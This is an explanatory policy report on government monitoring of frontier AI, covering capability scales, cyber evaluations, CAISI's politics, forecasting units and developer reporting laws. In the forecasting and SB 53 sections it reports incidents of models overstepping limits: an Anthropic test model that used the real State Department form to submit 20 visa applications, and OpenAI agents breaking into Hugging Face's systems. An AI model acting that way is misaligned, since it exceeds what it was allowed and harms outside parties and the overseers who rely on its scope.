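CAISI places models on a single scale of cyber capability using a method based on item response theory, which exam boards also use. Its analysts use the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. They can then compare models that took partly different tests, without knowing how long each task would take a person.

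On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points higher solves it 76 per cent of the time, and one 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or 91 per cent. The scale is good for showing whether one model is ahead of another, but a minister will find it harder to picture than hours of human work, and it doesn't show what the tasks are.

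In July 2026, CAISI and AISI used this scale in a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the best American models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the range once in ten attempts. Its position on CAISI's scale had a larger margin of error than the other models' positions because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while theirs came from more tasks in more areas. Carnegie Mellon University developed that benchmark, so this government result also depended on outside work.

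CAISI has made more than 40 assessments, but they count as monitoring only where they repeat the same measurement. Its capability scale does this for cyber skills, as long as the centre keeps adding new models to it and publishing the results.

### CAISI's legal and political position

NIST's first AI testing body was the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under President Trump's direction, would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and make it industry's primary point of contact (NIST, 2025). By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

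Congress has not established the centre in law, so a commerce secretary could change its purpose by announcement, and a future one could probably close it the same way. The centre has no legal power to demand a model from a developer. It signed voluntary access agreements in May 2026, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that work with it. Its scientists examine some models before release.

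The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and removed him within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who say only that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was going through onboarding. Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head.

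The centre also became less open. In June the press reported that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. The same month, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified review of AI models' cyber capabilities with a leading role for the National Security Agency. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much as possible, arguing that open results help other researchers and companies. CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment a month later and updated it in August, so the halt wasn't complete at that point. In November, however, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

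In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but a statistical series loses much of its value once readers suspect that someone chooses which results to release.

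By early December the administration was also working with AI companies on a form of self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. It would judge whether the companies were keeping to their September accord with Trump. Auditors may find faults that a government tester would miss, but nobody will be able to combine their findings into a trend unless the auditors all use the same tests.

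### Staff, money and computing

The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, reported that the responsible department had employed just one experienced frontier AI researcher in June 2023. By December 2025, the government was describing AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. Britain built that capacity in two and a half years, which is fast for a civil service that competes with AI companies for the same people.

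CAISSI gets $10 million a year. According to ABC News, that is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would put AISI's at roughly $80 million. It is less than half of the $22.7 million that Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, though that grant may cover more than a year.

Running the tests costs relatively little. According to AISI, one attempt at a cyber range using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850. At the same price per token, ten attempts at each of the 96 tasks in AISI's full cyber set would cost about $2,000, even if every attempt used its full allowance of 2.5 million tokens. CAISI could afford that many times over. Most of the money has to go to the people who write the tasks, build the simulated networks and find out how much a model can do.

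Institutes will have to spend more on computing if they want to measure a model's full ability. AISI found that models would probably still improve with more than 100 million tokens per attempt, and that the newest models gain the most from higher limits. A fixed limit therefore understates the best models' ability by more each year. One solution is to test every model twice, once with the old limit to track the trend and once with a much higher limit to estimate its full ability. AISI did something similar when comparing open and closed models, and found that the closest matches stayed the same when it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

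### Closed models and open-weight models

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models only if the developers agree. AISI's arrangements include a research partnership with Google DeepMind and memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. AISI added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

This access also let the testers in the Kimi K3 study switch off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. With the safeguards on, they would partly have measured how often a model refuses to help. If a company ended its cooperation, an institute could still buy access to the public version, but it couldn't test the model before release or without safeguards. An institute that needs access to the next model also has a reason to avoid embarrassing its developer. AISI does publish unwelcome results, such as the weaknesses in every system's safeguards, but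 its Trends Report didn't name the company whose safeguards failed in ten minutes.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so an institute can test the model without permission. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) replaced the outside figures from the Trends Report with AISI's own, at least for cyber skills. It matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their release dates.

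GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 separate cyber tasks, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers the range result weaker because it has few ranges. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

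The method can date only closed models that an open model has already matched, so the shorter lag doesn't mean that open models are about to catch up. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large jumps in April, and GLM-5.2 matched neither. If open models took until February 2027 to match them, the lag would be ten months, but nobody could have measured that in July 2026. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models.

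### General progress, compute and cost

Most of AISI's tests concern security: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and whether people could lose control of a model. The Trends Report also includes some social research, such as a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain. It found that 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. AISI plans to measure how much AI speeds up scientific research. But an employment ministry that wants to know how well AI does bookkeeping or translation will find little in these results. It can't infer the answer from cyber scores, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its open-weight study.

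Neither institute publishes a regular series on training compute or cost, but AISI's open-weight study includes some prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These are single figures based on the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, where the cost may differ.

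AISI could turn such figures into a series with little extra work, since it already tracks how many tokens its tests use and developers publish their prices. A department could then see how quickly the price of a given level of cyber skill falls. Training compute is much harder for an institute to measure. Running a model thousands of times doesn't show how many operations went into training it, and downloading an open-weight model doesn't provide the training logs.

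## Horizon-scanning and forecasting units inside government

A testing institute can tell ministers what today's models do on the skills it chose to test. Ministers also have to decide which future problems to prepare for, and many governments use horizon scanning for that. A horizon-scanning unit gathers early signs of change, ranks the risks they point to, and often writes scenarios for several possible futures. It rarely runs a model itself and works mostly from other people's data, such as research papers, expert interviews, company announcements and the charts of groups like Epoch AI and METR.

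To rank risks, analysts usually estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Suppose they give AI-assisted fraud a 50 per cent chance of costing £10 million this year, and a power grid failure a 1 per cent chance of costing £5 billion. The expected losses are £5 million and £50 million, so the grid ranks first. But if experts disagree about whether the chance of a grid failure is 0.1 or 3 per cent, the expected loss could be anywhere from £5 million to £150 million, and the grid's place in the ranking depends mostly on which experts the analysts ask.

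### Britain's 2023 scan of frontier AI

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, carried out one of the first official scans of frontier AI before AISI existed. Its staff spent April to September 2023 reading the literature and consulting more than 50 experts. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* describes what models could already do and lists what more general systems would still need, such as better memory, planning and autonomy. It also sets out five scenarios for 2030, which differ in factors such as who owns the models, how well safety measures work and how the public feels about AI. A department can test a proposed policy against all five to see where it fails.

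The experts' dates for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI system that matches people across most tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some experts said it would never arrive. The office pointed out that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in saying so, while independent experts generally couldn't examine the models. Some experts thought more compute and data would be enough, and others thought progress would need new technical ideas. The office also named four developments that could stall the existing approach: a shortage of compute, a plateau in the gains from scaling, a lack of good training data, and weak demand. This list is more useful to a monitoring office than the range of dates, because officials can check each item every year.

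The UK Government paper called it "almost certain" that frontier models would improve over the next few years, provided developers still had data, compute, money and skills. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means a chance of at least 95 per cent. The prediction was correct but safe, and the office said it was unclear which capabilities would arrive or when. In 2023 it described an early AI agent, AutoGPT, that frequently got stuck in a loop. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could complete AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The office had listed greater autonomy among the things future systems would need, but officials deciding when to pay for better cyber defences also needed to know when it would arrive.

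The office was wary of giving a quantitative forecast. It called such forecasting a limited tool that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress and can miss the effects of regulation, public acceptance or several AI systems working together. This criticism is fair when a forecast is used alone. Scenarios can cover all of these effects but, unlike forecasts, cannot be scored for accuracy afterwards.

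### Making a scan continuous

A scan ages quickly if nobody repeats it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which this British research institute wrote with support from a government research programme, examined what a permanent monitoring function would need. It found that Britain lacked the infrastructure and tools to track AI, and that the existing outside trackers left several gaps:

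- Epoch AI depended on what developers published, so its database missed unreleased models.
- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relied on news stories and users' reports, which favour spectacular failures over small, common ones.
- Benchmarks measured performance but seldom effects on society, and there were no standard tests for bias.
- Volunteers or small nonprofits ran some of the trackers and could stop at any time.

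The institute wanted the government to use powers that outsiders lack, such as requiring developers to report compute and training data in a standard form. It didn't want central government to collect everything, since a medical regulator, for example, already knows the companies that sell diagnostic tools and can judge whether a new one matters. But if hundreds of products depended on the same general-purpose model, every regulator would send the model's developer similar questions. The institute therefore proposed a central body that would deal with these developers directly, pass on the regulators' concerns and look for faults that recur across sectors.

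It recommended starting small pilots immediately: a national record of AI harms, regular figures on compute, and a request that developers announce large training runs in advance. To support the national record, it cited a survey of 51 experts, 96 per cent of whom agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. The government had promised central functions for horizon scanning and risk assessment in March 2023, but the first versions weren't due for more than a year. In early 2024 it announced a team in the technology department to monitor risks across sectors, which became known as the Central AI Risk Function. A central team of this kind can compare risks that individual regulators see only in part, but it still depends on information from regulators and developers.

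AISI's Societal Resilience team collects more of its own evidence. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team studies how people and organisations use AI after release, including uses that developers didn't anticipate or employers didn't approve. It scrapes data, runs experiments with users, funds outside researchers through grants, and gives the government risk assessments. It started with four risks: dependence on AI for critical decisions such as running an energy grid, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. It also plans to develop indicators for tracking risks as AI use spreads.

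The team prioritises risks that it thinks it can track. That makes sense for a small team, but a risk nobody can yet observe may never get an indicator, so its absence from the dashboard does not mean the risk is low.

The European Commission has run a monitoring service, AI Watch, at its Joint Research Centre. When the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed it in 2023, AI Watch published a yearly index and dashboards of investment and national strategies. Its coverage was broad, but it concentrated on Europe while much of the frontier work was happening elsewhere, and the dashboards didn't use live data. AI Watch had found that policymakers couldn't judge what AI systems can do from benchmark scores alone. The AI Act has since given the EU's AI Office a different source of early warnings, a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the Office to a model that may pose a systemic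 risk. Developers also have to supply documents to the Office.

Japan has a much longer record of official technology forecasting. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has asked large panels of experts when particular technologies will arrive. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Five years is a reasonable interval for materials or medicine, but if AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months persisted, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would double almost 13 times between surveys.

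### The US Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Other members come from agencies including the National Security Agency and the health department. The members all have other jobs, so the force looks more like a cabinet committee than a forecasting unit with its own analysts.

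The force has to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of a charter that POLITICO obtained, it covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and singles out biosecurity and threats to the water supply. The force has 120 days, though the White House chief of staff can extend its term or move its functions to another agency. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the deadline is in mid-February 2027.

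At that first meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to study AI risk. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force also formed three committees, which CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes as covering incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Information about jobs and the economy will go to the Department of Labor. This is conventional horizon scanning, except that the task force also wants companies to send it warnings directly.

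A forecasting unit that reads papers and interviews experts has little chance of learning about an incident in a developer's own testing unless the developer reports it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one such incident. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, across May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

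The force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. By November the emphasis had shifted to incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that members of the force asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, companies had often disclosed earlier incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

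Limiting liability may well bring in more reports, but it will make changes in their number harder to interpret. Suppose 100 incidents happen in each half of a year, and companies report 20 per cent of them before the change and 60 per cent after it. The official count rises from 20 to 60 even though the number of incidents stays the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already identified this problem, along with under-reporting by companies that fear penalties.

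The Justice Department, which created its own AI task force in October, could be a second source of information. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open investigations involving AI. Those cases may involve conduct that companies would not disclose voluntarily, but they will cover only what prosecutors choose to pursue.

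In December the force met companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January. The White House also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption needs this kind of judgement, but the assessment includes no probability or date, so nobody can later check how accurate it was.

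### Forecasting tournaments and classified markets

Governments have tested whether forecasters can do better than such verbal assessments. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five research teams to compete at predicting world events. The teams recruited volunteers and asked them questions with a clear answer and a deadline, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Each team combined its volunteers' answers into one probability per question and updated it daily.

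IARPA graded the teams with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is:

score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many events that each have a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who always says 70 averages 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90 averages 0.25, the same as always saying 50. Honest probabilities therefore give the best expected score.

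The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock led with his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers, won clearly. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that it beat IARPA's control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project gave some volunteers short training in probability, put some into teams, and grouped the most accurate 2 per cent together as "superforecasters". It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the combined probability away from 50 per cent. The reason for this last step is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member. One formula for it is:

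adjusted probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent.

From 2010, US intelligence agencies also ran their own forecasting system, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, on a classified network. Employees with security clearances traded on the likelihood of events, including many from IARPA's tournament. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the superforecasters had done about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. Many people have repeated that figure, often as proof that amateurs forecast better than intelligence professionals.

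Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with government analysts' classified prediction market in 2015 and found that the project's best method was more accurate. That method was a weighted and adjusted poll, while the analysts were using a thinly traded market. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the comparison in 2022 and concluded that the method of combining forecasts explained part of the gap. A market that the project ran with its own volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market. Classified access doesn't seem to have given the analysts much of an advantage on these questions, but the comparison doesn't show that they were worse forecasters.

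In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found the classified market more accurate than the forecasts in ordinary intelligence reports. Those reports mostly express likelihood in words, so readers first had to translate the forecasts into probabilities. The psychologist David Mandel replied that it was too soon to conclude the market was more accurate, since some of the error could come from the translation. An agency could settle the question in future by writing a probability next to each judgement.

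Britain opened a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, to its officials in April 2020. A year later *The Economist* reported that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. They averaged only about eight each, too few to tell which officials forecast well. The American market closed in 2020 after ten years, so official forecasting systems can shut down just like privately funded ones.

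### Would this work for AI?

The tournaments show that a government can organise good forecasts of events less than about a year away, and that training and careful aggregation help. Some AI questions fit that format, such as whether a developer will release, before June, an open-weight model that completes one of AISI's cyber ranges. Questions about employment in 2035 don't fit it, because forecasters would wait nine years to find out whether they were right, and the tournaments give little reason to trust their forecasts until then.

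AI questions are also harder to settle because the answer can depend on the method of measurement, as it did for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster who gave a 90 per cent chance that the model's horizon would exceed ten hours would score 0.01 under METR's standard method and 0.81 if only its private tasks were counted. Before asking such a question, a government unit would have to choose the method and decide how to handle any later corrections to METR's data.

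Past errors don't suggest a simple correction either. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2021 analysis that found Metaculus forecasters tended to expect AI developments too early. The METR staff member's software forecasts for 2026 erred in the other direction, and a unit that pushed every date back would have made that kind of error worse.

Access to private information might help a government forecast AI better than it forecast geopolitics. According to the UK Government paper, people inside frontier companies may know more than outsiders about the timing and abilities of their next models. Officials who see unreleased models or confidential reports would share some of that knowledge, which could matter a great deal over six months. To test whether this access helps, a government could give the same dated questions to these officials and to outside forecasters, combine each group's answers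 in the same way, and publish the scores once the answers are no longer sensitive.

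## Laws that make frontier developers report to the state

Since 2023, the US federal government, the European Union and three American states have adopted reporting requirements for frontier developers. Most of these requirements apply above a compute threshold, but developers mainly have to report on safety. Only a few of the required items could be used to track compute, cost or capability over time.

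### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It covered companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. It also covered anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official gazette, set these triggers until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

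- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences
- a cluster in a single data centre, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, would reach the cluster trigger. Running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Officials with a list of such clusters could therefore identify some of the developers able to train a model above the threshold before training began. They would miss others, because 50,000 of the same chips could do the same work in 58 days without reaching the cluster trigger.

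Model developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, how they protected the training and the parameters, and the results of red-team tests. In these tests, people try to make a model do something dangerous. Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. Of the data collected under any of these regimes, the cluster figures were the most useful for tracking a trend because they were numbers in a common unit.

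Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry to assess whether it can support national defence. The Act allows subpoenas, inspections of books and premises, and sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers were committed to certain categories of safety test but didn't yet have to follow a common standard. BIS could therefore learn what each company had found, but it couldn't rank the models or measure progress from year to year.

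In September 2024 BIS proposed to collect the information every quarter. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October if it planned a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. BIS would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would keep filing for seven more quarters to confirm that it had nothing to report. These filings would have helped statisticians distinguish companies with no reportable activity from companies that had not answered.

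BIS also specified how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and a chip's rated speed excludes "sparsity", a feature that skips zeros and can double the advertised figure. Without these two rules, owners of identical clusters could report numbers that differ by a factor of four. But BIS also proposed raising the network-speed threshold for reporting clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a list of clusters under the new definition would not have been comparable with one under the old.

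BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Although the government had subpoena powers, BIS publicly relied on a page by Epoch AI to show that the model threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". BIS had run its own mandatory survey eight months earlier but gave no figures from it, probably because the answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act.

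BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states. Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, but that order directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's already revoked order. The only collection BIS described publicly was the January 2024 survey, and a single survey can't show a trend.

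Ansari argues that the order nonetheless proved that compute reporting can be administered and that cloud companies can report on their customers. The survey supports the first claim, at least for a few large companies. The second claim goes too far, because the order only told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies, and in January 2024 Boak described those rules as a draft.

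The US federal government hasn't replaced the reporting duty. The cyber review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The review selects models by capability rather than compute. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

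### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

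Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training data, the compute and time used to train it, and its known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, developers must add their evaluation results and report serious incidents.

This makes the AI Act the only one of these regimes that lists a model's training compute and energy use as data fields. The documents stay in the companies' files unless the AI Office requests them, so the figures become a time series only if it asks every developer for them at regular intervals. A developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the compute, but that estimate can't serve as a check on the compute figure because it carries over any error in it.

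The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Incorrect or misleading answers can also bring a fine. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a data series that starts now would at first be incomplete for older models.

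### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a start-up that spends billions of dollars on training but sells very little would not count.

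Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Before they release a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, limits and safety assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

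All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must include the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. California's attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation.

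None of these documents has to contain a compute figure, so officials learn that a developer has passed 10^26 operations but not whether it has passed 10^27. According to the Assembly's analysis, the law also sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so each company can report capability in its own way. A separate California law, AB 2013, makes companies disclose more about their training data (CalMatters, 2025). If they disclose how much data they used, outside analysts could better estimate compute for models whose size they know.

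The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may leave out a case that many readers would consider the most important of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The law defines critical incidents narrowly. For example, a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured.

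### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews the year since California passed SB 53. It presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, developers, who have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

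Singer and colleagues note that some risks went from hypothetical to documented during that year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They call the law a critical first step, but think California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. Ideally, both would be settled before the first count, because changing either later would make the figures hard to compare over time.

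One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them.

The advocacy group ARI is more critical in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism seems right about routine checks, and Singer and colleagues come close to conceding it when they call for a stronger system of verification.

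California has since taken a step in that direction with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813 will set up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. An auditor may well catch a developer that ignores its own safety framework, but the audit will not show how much compute the developer used unless it also covers training logs.

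### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The safety frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than California's, at 72 hours.

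New York has also added a registration duty. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. It doesn't cover compute, but it gives the office a list of developers to survey. Large developers also pay a share of the disclosure system's running costs, so the system's budget, unlike Epoch AI's, doesn't depend on a donor.

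AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. A company that fails to file its disclosure faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is too little to worry a developer with revenue above $500 million.

Illinois passed SB 315 in mid-2026. The law requires developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments and to report critical incidents to the state. The accountancy firm KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the other two laws, with some additional requirements, and expects that similar state laws could together become a national standard in practice. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus, and lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The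 states are converging on requiring published safety frameworks but have not agreed on common measurements.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers design their own safety measures, but not to let them choose how to report numbers, since totals and trends require everyone to count the same way.

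The states' figures would also be difficult to add up, because a developer covered by all three laws may have to report the same incident in each state, and the total would then count it three times. Readers can't remove the duplicates if the published reports don't identify the company or the model, and California's won't.

### Federal bills and the challenge to state laws

Congress could replace these laws with a single federal duty. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The accountancy firm EY reports that the draft would require outside audits, transparency reports and incident reports from frontier developers. In July the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a discussion draft, and also listed a House bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain AI models before release. Neither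 EY's summary nor the Research Service's includes a requirement to report compute or spending regularly.

President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI without waiting for Congress. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress for a uniform national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. Wiener objected that the administration wouldn't regulate AI itself and was telling the states not to either.

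A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The three laws were still on the books in October 2026, when AEI compared them, and Newsom had called for national rules a month earlier.

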